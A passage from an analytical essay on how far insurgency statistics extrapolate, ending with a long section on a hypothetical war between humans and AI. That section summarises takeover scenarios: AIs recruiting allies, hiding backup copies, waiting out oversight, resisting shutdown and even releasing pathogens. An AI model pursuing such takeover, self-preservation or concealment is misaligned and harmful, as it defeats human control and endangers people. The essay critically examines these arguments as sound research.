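Exact intervals and permutation tests assume that each war is an independent trial, but many wars are not. A coup in Lisbon in April 1974 brought in a government that gave up Portugal's African empire, which ended the wars in Angola, Guinea-Bissau and Mozambique. RAND's 89-case study counts them as three government defeats. A researcher who links these defeats to something the three wars had in common, such as conscript troops or a poor ruling country, therefore has one independent observation rather than three.

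The 30-case study has similar clusters. Five of its wars grew out of the break-up of the Soviet Union (Moldova, Abkhazia, Nagorno-Karabakh, Tajikistan and Chechnya) and three out of the break-up of Yugoslavia (Croatia, Bosnia and Kosovo). Governments lost seven of these eight wars. Many of the states were new and had weak armies, and Russia was involved in several of the wars. Four others, in Afghanistan, Cambodia, El Salvador and Nicaragua, ended between 1990 and 1992, as the superpowers cut their aid to both governments and rebels.

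Survey researchers use a formula for the number of independent cases that a clustered sample is worth:

effective N = N / [1 + (m − 1) × r]

Here m is the number of cases in each cluster and r is the correlation between outcomes within a cluster. As a hypothetical example, if the 59 core wars fell into clusters of four with a correlation of 0.3, they would provide about as much information as 31 independent wars. The interval for the "crush them" gap would widen from 15–63 points to about 6–72.

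RAND warned that the 86 phases of its 30 wars were not independent, since each phase depends on the one before it, and based its main results on one phase per war. Wars that share a sponsor or an empire need similar caution. A simple check is to drop one such group of wars at a time and see whether the finding holds. If a result disappears without the post-Soviet wars, for example, it may reflect the Soviet collapse rather than insurgency in general.

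### Better tests

The most useful test of a model is whether it can predict the outcomes of wars that weren't used to build it. With so few cases, researchers often leave out one war, build the model from the rest, predict the missing outcome, and repeat this for every war. For RAND's scorecard, they would have to choose the practices and cut-offs again each time, because otherwise the omitted war would already have influenced them. A stricter test would leave out whole clusters of wars, for example by building the scorecard without the five post-Soviet wars and then trying to predict their outcomes.

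Researchers could also test the scorecard on wars that have ended since 2010, including those in Afghanistan and Syria, if they finalize it before coding those wars. They should state in advance which phase they will score and what result would count as failure. For wars still under way, they could publish a probability that the government will win by a given date. The two Afghan exercises gave no such probability and only placed the war on a scale of past winners and losers.

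Other researchers can already run some of these tests, because RAND published its codes. A companion volume to *Victory Has a Thousand Fathers* gives the codes for all 76 factors in every phase of the 30 wars, and RAND invites readers to try other cut-offs. Readers can therefore see which judgements they dispute, but not whether a second analyst would have made the same ones. RAND said that coding every case twice would have cost too much, and it accepted that some of its codes were probably wrong.

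Language models could make a second coding affordable, if researchers first check them against careful human work. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, tested several models on political texts that people had already coded, including reports of protests and political violence. The models had trouble following the written definitions at first, but training them on human-coded examples improved their performance substantially. They were small and much weaker than the models of 2026, so the study is more useful for showing how to check a model than for estimating how well a current one would do.

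Using a model to code whole wars would be harder to validate than using it to code short reports. Experts would have to code a random selection of phases of the wars without seeing the model's answers, then compare their codes with the model's, factor by factor. They would also have to check whether hindsight affects the model's ratings, because histories of the Vietnam War in its training data include the outcome. One way is to give the model the same evidence with different endings and see whether its rating of the government's competence changes.

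## How far a finding can be carried beyond its data

Even a complete, correctly coded dataset of past wars would not show whether the next war will follow the same pattern. The pattern in existing datasets has already changed sharply once. By Lyall and Wilson's count, the great powers' success rate fell from nearly 81 per cent before the First World War to 40 per cent after it. If the underlying rate had stayed the same, a gap this large would occur by chance about once in 10,000 times.

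### Why incumbents stopped winning

Lyall and Wilson blame mechanised armies. Until the First World War, most armies bought, requisitioned or stole their supplies from people near the fighting. Soldiers who had to find food in the villages every day learned who held power there and who was feuding with whom. They were often brutal, but they usually knew whom to punish and whom to recruit. Railways and steamships began to reduce this dependence on locals in the 1870s. A modern army needs fuel and spare parts that no village can supply, so its soldiers meet fewer local people and struggle to tell rebels from civilians.

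In *Retribution Must Succeed Rebellion*, MacDonald (2013) argues that politics matters more than vehicles and that counterinsurgency itself did not fundamentally change. In his account, nineteenth-century empires had determined governments at home, little interference from foreign powers, plenty of local collaborators and the freedom to choose which rebellions to fight. Their successors faced apathetic publics and hostile superpowers, and struggled to find collaborators.

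Arreguín-Toft attributes strong powers' growing losses to strategy. Strong powers tend to win when both sides fight in the same way and to lose when the weaker side refuses open battle, so they lose more often as more of their opponents turn to guerrilla warfare. This can explain only part of the fall in Lyall and Wilson's data, because the rebels in those data fought mainly as guerrillas in both periods. Foreign support for rebels also explains little of the fall, since adjusting for it barely narrows the gap between the periods. Nationalism is harder to measure, so Lyall and Wilson rely on indirect evidence for it, the poor record of occupiers after 1918. Counting the nineteenth-century wars missing from the data could change the size of the fall, but probably not its direction.

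The data on these wars cannot show which explanation is right, but each leads to a different forecast. Suppose a great power today sent lightly equipped infantry to live among the population of an occupied country. If mechanisation caused the decline, that army's chance of winning should return much of the way to its earlier level. If MacDonald is right, its chance should improve little, because it would still face the same public, rivals and shortage of collaborators.

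Even a careful forecast made in 1900 from earlier wars would have been badly wrong about the next century. Lyall and Wilson list 105 wars from before that year, with a success rate of about 80 per cent. The usual 95 per cent interval for that many wars runs from 72 to 88 per cent, far above the great powers' later rate of 40 per cent. More wars from the same era would have narrowed the interval around the same wrong forecast.

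One way to score a probability forecast is to square its distance from the result, counted as 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, so that lower scores are better. Someone who gave great powers an 80 per cent chance in every war after 1918 would have averaged

0.4 × (1 − 0.8)² + 0.6 × (0 − 0.8)² = 0.40

Saying 50 per cent every time would have scored 0.25. The best available base rate was worse than a coin toss.

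### Inside and outside the data

Extrapolation is applying a finding to a case unlike any in the data that produced it. The trouble with it is easy to see in the great powers' two success rates. Here are three simple models that all match both rates exactly, with their forecasts for a third era:

| Model | Before the First World War | After it | Next era |
|---|---|---|---|
| One permanent drop | 81% | 40% | 40% |
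| Odds fall by the same proportion each era | 81% | 40% | 9% |
| Success falls by the same number of points each era | 81% | 40% | −1% |

The last forecast is impossible, so that model cannot hold indefinitely. Past wars give no reason to prefer one of the other two models over the other. A confidence interval would not reveal the problem, because researchers calculate it by assuming their model is correct.

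With only one predictor, anyone can see when a new case is outside the range of the old ones. It is much harder with ten. King and Zeng, in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals* (2006), propose a test based on the convex hull, the smallest region that contains all the data and every straight line between any two points in it. For two predictors, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points on a chart. A new case x is inside the hull if it is a weighted average of recorded cases:

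x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. Estimating the outcome of a case inside the hull is interpolation, and doing so for a case outside it is extrapolation.

Take five invented wars, scored from 0 to 10 on the government's strength and on foreign aid to the rebels:

| War | Government strength | Foreign aid |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 |
| B | 3 | 8 |
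| C | 5 | 5 |
| D | 8 | 3 |
| E | 9 | 1 |

A new war with strength 5 and aid 6 is inside the hull, since it equals 60 per cent of B plus 40 per cent of D. A war with strength 9 and aid 9 is outside, although each value occurs separately in the table. Its scores add up to 18, while those of every recorded war, and therefore of any weighted average of them, add up to 11 at most.

King and Zeng also measure how far a new case is from the recorded ones. For each predictor, they divide the difference between two cases by the range of the data, then average the results. The war with strength 9 and aid 9 is 0.44 from its nearest neighbour, D, which means that they differ by an average of 44 per cent of each predictor's range. The war inside the hull is only 0.06 from C. This second measure is useful because the middle of a hull can be empty, so a new case can be inside the hull but far from any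 recorded war.

Distance matters because it limits how much two models can disagree. If two models give about the same answer in the middle of the data, and their slopes never exceed L₁ and L₂, then

gap between their predictions ≤ (L₁ + L₂) × distance from the data

This is an upper limit, so different models may still agree about distant cases. But the further a case is from the data, the more the answer can depend on the researcher's choice of model rather than on the wars.

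The test's result depends on which predictors the researcher includes. In 1900, few people would have thought to include a variable for motor vehicles, because it would have been zero in every case. A mechanised army could therefore have fallen well inside the hull, although adding that variable would have put every mechanised army outside it. The same is true of anything that has never varied, including the fact that both sides in every recorded insurgency were human.

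Many ordinary research questions fail the test. King and Zeng used data on 5,814 country-years, each one country in one year, to ask what would have happened if each autocracy had been a full democracy and each full democracy an autocracy. Only 28 per cent of these imagined cases were inside the hull. Poland returning to autocracy in 1990 was inside because the data included autocracies much like Poland, but Canada becoming an autocracy in 1996 was outside. The result for a country can also change over time. King and Zeng (2007), in *When Can History Be Our Guide?*, found that full democracy in Haiti was inside the hull in the early 1990s but outside it by 1996, because conditions there had worsened so much.

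### Two models of peacekeeping

King and Zeng applied their test to an influential study of civil wars, published in 2000, in which Michael Doyle and Nicholas Sambanis examined whether United Nations operations help to build a lasting peace. In Doyle and Sambanis's model, an operation multiplied the odds of success by 23 if it went beyond keeping the sides apart and took on work such as economic reconstruction, institutional reform and the oversight of elections. Only seven of the 122 wars in the model had an operation of this kind.

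Estimating that effect requires comparing each war with an imagined version in which the UN made the opposite choice. King and Zeng checked each of the 122 imagined wars and found none inside the hull. On average, 1.3 per cent of the real wars, fewer than two, were near each imagined one.

They then made one small change to the model, letting the effect of a UN operation vary with the length of the war. The new version fitted very slightly better, with a log-likelihood of −44.9 against −45.6 (closer to zero is better). The two models gave almost the same chance of success for all but six of the real wars, but their estimates for the imagined wars had little in common. Where the original model gave an imagined war a 50 per cent chance of success, the new one could give almost anything from 0 to 100 per cent.

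The practical advice changed too. UN operations helped most after short wars in the original model, but after wars of about ten years in the new one. For the very shortest wars, the new model estimated that UN operations multiplied the odds by about 1.3 instead of 23, and an effect of 1.3 was statistically indistinguishable from none.

Sambanis and Doyle objected that the test would reject any dataset as small as theirs. King and Zeng replied in *Detecting Model Dependence in Statistical Inference* by drawing 122 random cases from a survey experiment, where 79 per cent of the imagined cases were inside the hull. A small dataset therefore does not necessarily fail the test, although one with many predictors is more likely to. King and Zeng later accepted, in *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals* (2009), that their test may be too strict if a researcher can justify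 stronger assumptions, which the data cannot confirm. They claim that these 122 wars cannot settle whether UN operations work, not that the operations fail, and they leave open how much weight to give Doyle and Sambanis's interviews and visits.

Two rules from RAND's 30-case study have no practices in common, but both correctly classify every war as a government victory or defeat. No government in the data therefore met one rule without meeting the other. If a future government did, one rule would predict victory and the other defeat, and the study's data could not show which was right.

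### Carrying a cause to a new setting

Suppose that researchers had settled what causes victory in the recorded wars. They would still need a reason to expect the same effect elsewhere. The computer scientists Elias Bareinboim and Judea Pearl worked out when such a transfer is legitimate, a property they call transportability. A researcher first has to say which mechanisms differ between the old setting and the new one, and then has to measure whatever is needed to adjust for the differences. In the simplest case the adjustment is

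P\*(win | do(x)) = Σ P(win | do(x), z) × P\*(z)

Here do(x) means someone brings about x rather than just observing it. The star marks the new setting, z is the feature that differs between the settings, and Σ means adding up over all values of z.

Imagine that closing a border raises the government's chance of winning by 30 points when rebels get most of their supplies from abroad, and by 5 points when they get them locally:

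| Rebels' main supplies | Gain from closing the border | Share of recorded wars | Share of new wars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign | 30 points | 80% | 20% |
| Local | 5 points | 20% | 80% |
| Average gain | | 25 points | 10 points |

Someone who applied the average from the recorded wars would expect 25 points and get 10. The adjusted figure is right provided that, for each type of rebel, closing a border has the same effect in both settings, and that someone can find out how the new rebels get their supplies. If those rebels are supplied by air, neither row applies, and reweighting the recorded wars will not give an estimate of the effect.

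The formula also needs reliable effects as inputs. For insurgencies, researchers have not firmly established the average effect of sanctuary or sponsorship, let alone a separate effect for each type of war. For now, transportability is therefore more useful as a checklist than as a calculation. Someone using it in 1900, for example, would have asked why an extra battalion helped to defeat rebels. If it helped because its soldiers learned about the villages where they bought their food, the estimate would not apply to a battalion that brought its food by lorry.

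### Which wars are similar enough

Even to calculate a simple base rate, a researcher must decide which past cases to count. Any war belongs to many classes of wars, and each class has its own success rate. The logician John Venn described this difficulty, now called the reference class problem, in the nineteenth century.

Consider a government with weak democratic institutions that has foreign troops fighting on its side, against rebels who have a state sponsor and a willing host next door. The Afghan government was in roughly this position in 2010. Connable and Libicki's 89-case study offers several base rates for it, all from wars with a clear winner:

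| Reference class | Government wins |
|---|---|
| All wars | 28 of 54 (52%) |
| Government had direct foreign military support | 4 of 9 (44%) |
| Rebels had voluntary sanctuary | 12 of 32 (38%) |
| Rebels kept a state sponsor | 3 of 22 (14%) |
| Government was an anocracy | 1 of 8 (13%) |

Someone who saw the United States as the real incumbent could add the great powers' 40 per cent from Lyall and Wilson. None of these figures is a mistake. The broadest class has the most wars but mixes very different ones, while the narrower classes fit better but have too few wars to give a precise rate. Very few wars, if any, would meet all four conditions at once. A regression can combine the features, but only by assuming how they work together, which brings back the problem of model dependence.

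Statistics cannot settle which wars a finding applies to, because that depends on what one thinks decides wars. Lyall and Wilson argue that nineteenth- and twentieth-century insurgencies are comparable because the rebels all used guerrilla warfare. This way of fighting does not depend on any particular technology, and some historians trace it back to the Scythians who fought the Persian king Darius. MacDonald's account of the decline in incumbent victories suggests that the political setting matters more than how rebels fight. In a later article, *Civilized Barbarism* (2023), he treats colonial wars as a separate category, lists 193 of them between 1816 and 2003, and argues that colonial powers had distinctive reasons to harm civilians. Someone who accepts that view would not use the wars of the 1880s to forecast a modern government's fight against its own citizens.

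### Why use history at all

The usual alternative to a base rate is somebody's judgement, which has a poor record. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from nearly 300 political experts over about two decades, and reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that simple rules that projected recent trends forward were more accurate than the experts. People who study one case closely tend to notice what makes it special and forget how often similar cases have disappointed. A base rate is at least a check on that tendency. If governments in a similar position have won one time in four, someone who is sure that this one will win should be able to name the difference that justifies the confidence.

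But Tetlock's questions were mostly about the next few years in countries with a long record, where simple rules should do well. The forecaster of 1900 also had a simple rule, and it worked until the conditions it depended on changed.

Giving more weight to recent wars would have helped. Lyall and Wilson's data include 181 wars from 1900 to 2005, or about 1.7 a year. A forecaster who used only the latest 20 would have replaced the whole sample in about 12 years and come close to the new rate, although an estimate from so few wars would typically have been off by about 11 percentage points. This method works only if new wars keep occurring and only after forecasters have relied on an outdated rate for some years, and it can't help them predict the outcome of the first war of a new kind.

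A well-understood mechanism may support conclusions further beyond the data than a base rate or a regression coefficient can. The political scientist James Morrow made this point in response to King and Zeng, recalling a friend who had worked out what the world would look like if light travelled at 30 miles an hour. There were no data for light near that speed, but the theory of relativity was good enough to support an answer. King and Zeng agreed that theory can guide researchers where data cannot. They added that theory still needs testing, and that physicists had since slowed light to 38 miles an hour in a laboratory.

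Theories of insurgency are much less exact. An army that cannot tell rebels from civilians will probably punish the wrong people wherever fighters hide among a population. This reasoning gives the direction of an effect but not its size, and another mechanism may cancel the effect out. King and Zeng note that few theories in political science are precise enough to determine the form of a model. Researchers can also invent a mechanism after seeing the result, and they have already proposed several for the fall in incumbent victories.

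When a question is too far from the data, King and Zeng also suggest looking for cases closer to it, reporting openly how much the answer depends on the model, or asking a nearby question that the data can answer. For example, since no war shows what mechanisation would have done in a world without nationalism or decolonisation, a researcher could ask how incumbents fared as all three advanced together, for which there are many cases. The answer would be less useful to a general deciding whether to buy armoured vehicles, but it would require fewer assumptions.

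Researchers can also test a mechanism's other implications in familiar wars. If vehicles keep soldiers from learning about the people around them, foot patrols should gather better information than vehicle crews from the same army in the same district. If they do not, there is little reason to apply the mechanism to a war unlike any on record.

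## Applying the record to a war between humans and AI

Humans fought on both sides of every recorded insurgency, so a war between humans and artificial intelligence (AI) would be unlike any of them. Several writers have nevertheless drawn on conquests, revolutions and theories about the causes of war to judge how such a war might begin or end. Nobody appears to have used the insurgency datasets for this purpose, so anyone who wants to test an argument based on them would have to construct it first.

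### What writers have taken from past wars

In his short talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Daniel Kokotajlo argues against what he calls a simple model of takeover. In that model, an AI that starts in one laboratory would need god-like intelligence or technology, because it would have to be stronger than the rest of the world combined. His counterexamples are Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal within about six years, and Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro, who conquered the Aztecs and the Incas for Spain. Their guns took two minutes to reload, they fought mostly with swords, and Cortés and Pizarro both came close to disaster. Kokotajlo says they won by starting small and gaining allies with each victory. According to a comment on the talk, native allies made up 98 per cent of Cortés's army.

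Holden Karnofsky relies mainly on arithmetic in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He imagines an AI that can do anything a person can do remotely from a computer. He estimates that the computing power used to train the first such system could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year, equal to 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, buy more hardware and recruit human allies. He uses history only as an analogy, suggesting that hostile AIs would mostly behave well until they could act together, just as people planning a revolution avoid isolated attacks that are bound to fail.

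In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein asks whether such a war would start, not who would win it. He considers AI systems with roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with ours. They might form their own government or fight a guerrilla war inside an existing state, and he thinks weak states would be especially vulnerable. For that point he cites Fearon and Laitin, whose list of civil wars underlies RAND's datasets. But the work he cites is about where civil wars begin and does not show how often rebels win them.

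RAND has studied a war between humans and AI without using its own insurgency data. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, in which 11 to 14 participants played senior American officials. In the first turn, they faced a cyberattack by an unknown enemy. In the second, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried it out, were spreading through computer systems worldwide and had begun to take over factories. Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible.

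Novelists seem to have written more than analysts about organised human resistance after an AI has taken control. In a 2025 short story in Small Wars Journal, a publication on irregular warfare, a veteran of unconventional warfare advises rebels against a governing AI called Sky-GAN. He keeps the traditional principles of an underground movement but replaces its cells with an encrypted digital network. The story can help explore what resistance might involve, but it is not evidence of whether such a network would stay hidden, because its author decides that.

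### Which side would be the insurgent?

Goldstein, Karnofsky and RAND all treat the AI as the rebel. That fits the definition of an insurgency, since humans hold political authority today. The 36 per cent success rate for insurgents in RAND's 89-case study would then apply to the AI.

Karnofsky argues that rebellious AIs would need a "headquarters", meaning property where they could run servers and factories without humans shutting them down. Human allies might rent it for them, or a government might agree to protect it. An insurgency researcher would call the property a sanctuary and the government a state sponsor. Any evidence that sanctuaries and state sponsors help insurgents would therefore suggest that they would help AIs against humans.

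Humans would become the insurgents only after an AI had taken political authority from them. They would therefore face an opponent that had already defeated or outwitted the world's governments. Most incumbents in the datasets had done nothing comparable, so even if the 36 per cent were a fair estimate for rebels facing an ordinary government, it would probably be too high for rebels facing such an AI.

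The datasets might not include the decisive part of the conflict. *More Thoughts on the Human-AGI War*, a forum post, predicts slow, secret moves that never cause general alarm. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) A takeover that killed nobody would fall below every dataset's threshold for inclusion. In RAND's exercise, the opening attack kills 26 people in Los Angeles, just over the 25 deaths a year that UCDP requires. But UCDP also requires a named opponent and a stated dispute, and the AI agents in the exercise never communicate.

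### The argument in four premises

Suppose that an AI does hold power and that humans are fighting it. The optimistic argument from the record would run as follows:

1. Insurgents with certain traits, such as a refuge and foreign backing, have often beaten stronger opponents.
2. Those traits helped to cause the victories.
3. Human resisters would have the same traits.
4. The same causes would work against an AI.

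If all four hold, human resisters would have a reasonable chance.

The claim that insurgents have often beaten stronger opponents is the best supported. Survivorship bias inflates the recorded success rates, but the victories did happen. A larger problem is that many of the stronger opponents lost by giving up territory they could live without. Portugal, for example, could have fought on in Angola but chose to withdraw to its own territory. An AI whose data centres and power stations were in the disputed territory might have nowhere to withdraw to.

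Whether the traits caused the victories is much less certain, since sponsors may choose promising rebels and abandon failing ones.

The other two premises need a separate test for each predictor, because a trait that helps people fight a government may be missing or useless in a war against an AI.

### What the predictors would mean

**Sanctuary** across a border has often protected rebels because the government they were fighting did not want a war with its neighbour. An AI that had defeated or infiltrated the neighbouring government would have no such reason to stop at the border. The resisters would then need places that its sensors and machines could not reach, such as remote country without network connections. These places are more like an internal refuge than a willing host country, and Connable and Libicki found no correlation between holding territory and winning.

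Distance might protect resisters less than it did in the past. Goldstein points out that armies usually grow weaker the further they operate from home, and that an AI may not. This argument is more convincing for cyberattacks than for physical force, because a robot hunting people in a mountain range would still need energy, spare parts and a way to get there.

Sponsorship needs a state outside the war. If an AI controlled one country, other governments could arm the resisters there, but if it threatened every country, there might be no outside state to help. The closest group in the 89-case study would then be rebels with no outside support, who won 6 per cent of finished wars. But those rebels may have lacked sponsors because no state thought them worth backing, whereas human resisters would lack them because every state was already involved or defeated. The 6 per cent is therefore no safer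 to apply to this war than the 70 per cent for rebels who kept a sponsor.

A rival AI might act as a sponsor, though it could have aims of its own. Humans would not necessarily all be on the same side either. Park and Tegmark (2023) use a game-theoretic model to explain why groups that face a common threat gain by uniting, and why the threat gains by dividing them. For example, many native peoples joined the Spanish conquistadors against the Aztecs. An AI could offer some governments protection or wealth in return for help against the rest.

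Lyall and Wilson blame modern armies' defeats on their loss of contact with local people, but an AI might not need that contact. If it could read messages, follow phones and recognise faces, it might identify resisters without local informers and so remove one of guerrillas' main protections. It could also pay or threaten people to inform, as governments do.

If an AI depended on human labour, people resisting it would have leverage. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that people should monitor how far AI still needs humans to supply its labour, chips and power, as well as how capable it is. An AI that could not repair the electricity grid would be vulnerable to a strike by the people who can. But it would also deal with those workers every day, and might learn who was organising the strike. By Lyall and Wilson's reasoning, an opponent that depends on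 the population is easier to hurt but may be better informed. The datasets cannot show which effect would be larger, because no recorded incumbent combined this kind of dependence with an AI's ability to process information.

**Tolerance of losses** matters because guerrillas often win by inflicting more losses than their opponent will accept. The FLN, for example, won in Algeria through its influence on opinion in France. An AI would have no voters or bereaved families, and it could replace a destroyed copy from a backup. Losing data centres might still matter to it, as might delays to whatever it was trying to do. Nobody knows how much loss it would take to change its behaviour.

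*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* assumes that an AI loses less by fighting as its capability grows. Goldstein limits his analysis to AI of about human-level power for a similar reason, comparing a much stronger system to a person stepping on an anthill. If the AI kept improving, delay would also favour it, and holding out for ten years would be a poor strategy for the resisters. It would make more sense if they could damage the AI's hardware faster than the AI could replace it.

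**Willingness to bargain** decides whether a costly war can end in a settlement. Goldstein uses a standard model in which two sides, A and B, dispute something worth 1. A would win a war with probability p, and fighting would destroy a share d of the prize. War is then worth

p(1 − d) to A, and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B

These values add up to 1 − d, which is less than the whole, so some peaceful division is better for both sides than war. With p at 0.5 and d at 0.2, war is worth 0.4 to each side, so both would accept any deal that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6. But if each side believes it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, each values war at 0.56, and no division can give both that much.

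Goldstein expects humans and AI to disagree about their chances of winning because there is no track record of wars between them, and tests of AI ability do not show how likely an AI would be to win. Even if the sides agreed on their chances, a deal might not last. An AI that expected to be stronger next year could demand better terms then, so humans might prefer to fight now. Some compromises would themselves shift power between the sides. Accepting an off-switch would weaken the AI, for example, while allowing it to improve itself would reduce humans' power.

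Other writers disagree about how much an AI would want to bargain. One contributor to the discussion of *The Argument for Near-Term Human Disempowerment Through AI* finds compromise plausible, based on the view, common among social scientists, that war is usually costly. Totschnig (2023), in *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that an AI might see humans as a threat to its existence and try to eliminate them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes how fear on both sides could lead to conflict, as humans fear losing control and the AI expects them to shut it down.

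About a quarter of the finished wars in RAND's 89-case study had mixed outcomes, many of them settlements. This is weak evidence about how a war with an AI would end, because human enemies can partly check whether the other side has disarmed. Unlike a guerrilla who hands in a rifle, an AI that surrenders a server may still have a copy of itself elsewhere.

### What would count as a win or a draw

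The simplest definition of a human victory is that people regain control of their governments and can shut the AI down. They might never know whether they had won, since one hidden copy could restart the war. A coder who waited for proof that no copy remained could never close the case. Under UCDP's rule, the coder would close it after a calendar year with fewer than 25 deaths, but an AI could bring that about by waiting.

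Suppose instead that humans kept one continent and left the AI the rest. Connable and Libicki's rule counts rebels who break away with territory as having beaten the government, so this could be a human victory. Under Lyall and Wilson's rule, it would be a draw if the AI had granted only some of the rebels' demands. Many people would call it a catastrophe, because they would compare it with the world before the AI took over rather than with what the rebels held during the war, as the codes do.

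The datasets also code all defeats alike. When a government crushed a rebellion, most of the people for whom the rebels claimed to fight usually survived. In a war with AI, defeat could mean human extinction, and a 36 per cent chance of victory would not show how many of the other outcomes ended that way. A separate RAND report of May 2025, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, examined that question. According to The Sociable, a technology news site, it considered nuclear war, engineered pathogens and malicious changes to the climate as ways an AI might kill everyone. According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, the report found that this would be possible but extremely difficult. An AI could therefore defeat every human resistance movement without being able to kill everyone, or trying to.

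### Where the analogy is closer and where it fails

The analogy with insurgency depends on what the AI needs and how it rules. Three imagined cases show how far the predictors can change:

| Predictor | AI rules one country through a human government | AI rules directly but needs human workers | Self-sufficient AI with worldwide reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctuary | Neighbouring states may shelter resisters | Resisters can hide where its machines seldom go | Resisters can only try to stay undetected |
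| Sponsorship | Other states can send arms and money | Possible if some states remain independent | Only a rival AI could provide it |
| Labour and informants | Soldiers, police and officials can defect | Strikes can hurt it, but workers can also inform | It needs neither |
| Tolerance of cost | Human rulers and troops still bear losses | Lost production matters to it | Unknown, and possibly very high |
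| Bargaining | Officials can negotiate and may want an amnesty | Both sides have something to trade | It may gain little from a deal |

The closest match to past insurgencies would be a war against an AI that ruled one country through its existing government. People would still collect taxes, guard prisons and patrol the streets, and resisters could try to win them over. The war would resemble an insurgency against a government with unusually good advice and intelligence. The past success rate would probably still need adjusting, because guerrillas depend on secrecy, which better intelligence would make harder to keep.

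The record becomes a worse match as the AI replaces those people with machines. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* concludes that once AI no longer depends on humans, their only remaining leverage is the ability to harm its interests if bargaining fails. A self-sufficient AI might also win too quickly for an insurgency to develop. If it released a pathogen that killed most people within weeks, there would be no long struggle to compare with the recorded ones.

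An AI's power alone does not determine how it would treat people. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, would not necessarily cause a catastrophe even if it did not care about human interests. The paper considers four cases, each worse for humanity than the last. In the first, humans can credibly punish the AI. In the second, the AI is too strong to punish but must compete with rival AIs for what humans produce. In the third, it has no rivals, and in the fourth, it also has no long-term stake in humanity's future. These distinctions are more useful for thinking about a settlement than the average rate of mixed outcomes, but they come from economic theory and have not been tested against any real superintelligence.

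### How little a base rate settles

Someone may still feel that a rate from 73 finished wars must be better than nothing. The following formula shows how much it contributes:

P(success) = w × r + (1 − w) × u

Here r is the success rate from past wars, w is the probability that it applies to the new war, and u is the chance of success if it does not. With r at 0.36 and w at 0.2, and nothing known about u except that it lies between 0 and 1, the limits are

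lowest: 0.2 × 0.36 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.072

highest: 0.2 × 0.36 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.872

The chance of success is therefore between 7 and 87 per cent. The gap between the limits is always 1 − w, whatever the historical rate. Better coding of past wars can move the range up or down but cannot make it narrower. The table shows this for RAND's rate of outright insurgent victories, for the lower rate of 12 per cent that would follow if the datasets had missed about two-thirds of rebel groups and all of those had lost, and for the 62 per cent that results from counting mixed outcomes as successes:

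| Probability that the past rate applies | Past rate 12% | Past rate 36% | Past rate 62% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1–91% | 4–94% | 6–96% |
| 0.2 | 2–82% | 7–87% | 12–92% |
| 0.5 | 6–56% | 18–68% | 31–81% |
| 0.9 | 11–21% | 32–42% | 56–66% |

If w is 0.2, using the highest of these past rates instead of the lowest shifts the limits by only ten percentage points. For a war between humans and AI, whether the record applies at all matters much more than the disputes over coding and missing groups, important as those are to the study of insurgency.

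A forecaster could replace the range with a single figure by setting u at 50 per cent. The answer would be 0.2 × 0.36 + 0.8 × 0.5, or about 47 per cent. That looks like a historical estimate, but 40 of the 47 points come from the guess about u and only seven from the wars.

The weight of 0.2 is also a judgement. One could try to derive it by multiplying a 70 per cent chance that the traits caused past victories, a 60 per cent chance that human resisters would have them if so, and a 50 per cent chance that they would then work against an AI, which gives 0.21. Someone more confident might choose 90, 80 and 70 per cent and get 0.50, while a sceptic might choose 50, 30 and 20 per cent and get 0.03. Counting past cases cannot settle the disagreement, because nobody has recorded how often the old rates still held across a series of wars against new kinds of opponent. Measures of distance from the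 data, such as the convex hull, cannot supply the weight either, because they identify unfamiliar cases without estimating how likely a finding is to hold in them.

The formula also simplifies by treating the past rate as either applying or not. A refuge might help human resisters half as much as it helped past rebels, while a lack of sponsors might hurt them twice as much. Modelling these differences would require more numbers, which would all be guesses.

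Evidence about the AI itself would narrow the range much faster. Suppose engineers showed that the AI could run its power supply without people, and that resisters therefore had at most a 30 per cent chance of success in the cases where the historical rate does not apply. The upper limit would fall from 87 to 31 per cent (0.072 + 0.8 × 0.3), with no change to the data on past wars.

### What the record can be used for

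The record can still suggest what to ask about a particular AI:

- What does it need that only people can provide?
- Can it tell resisters from everyone else?
- Where can its sensors and machines not reach?
- Which states or rival AIs could help the resisters, and why would they?
- What losses would make it stop, and could either side check that the other was keeping a deal?

Some of these questions came up independently in RAND's exercise. According to Smith and colleagues, participants wanted to know who had launched the attack, what the AI wanted, how to communicate with it and which machines they could shut down. Participants also found that different answers could require incompatible policies. If China was responsible, they favoured preparing for military action against it, but if a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help to stop the AI spreading. They could not have learned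 from the history of insurgency which was true, but they could have learned that the identity of an enemy and its sponsors can be hard to establish.

Past wars can also refute a general rule. The American defeat in Vietnam and the Soviet defeat in Afghanistan are counterexamples to the claim that the stronger side always wins. One clear counterexample is enough, so most of the problems with coding, missing cases and small samples do not affect this argument. But the argument does not show how often the weaker side wins, or whether it could win against an AI.

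The evidence does not support an estimate of the probability that humans would win, or a claim that such a war would probably last ten years. It also does not support applying RAND's scorecard to the AI's conduct, because several items, such as the legitimacy of the government, assume that the incumbent needs some public consent. An AI that did not need it could score very low and still win.

### Pessimistic arguments under the same test

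Arguments that humans would lose must meet the same standard. The conquistadors are a sound counterexample to the claim that a small force can never conquer a much larger society, but Kokotajlo chose three famous successes, so they do not show how often small forces succeed. When someone at the talk asked about failed attempts, he guessed that half a dozen to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died. He said he did not know the full answer for the rest of the world.

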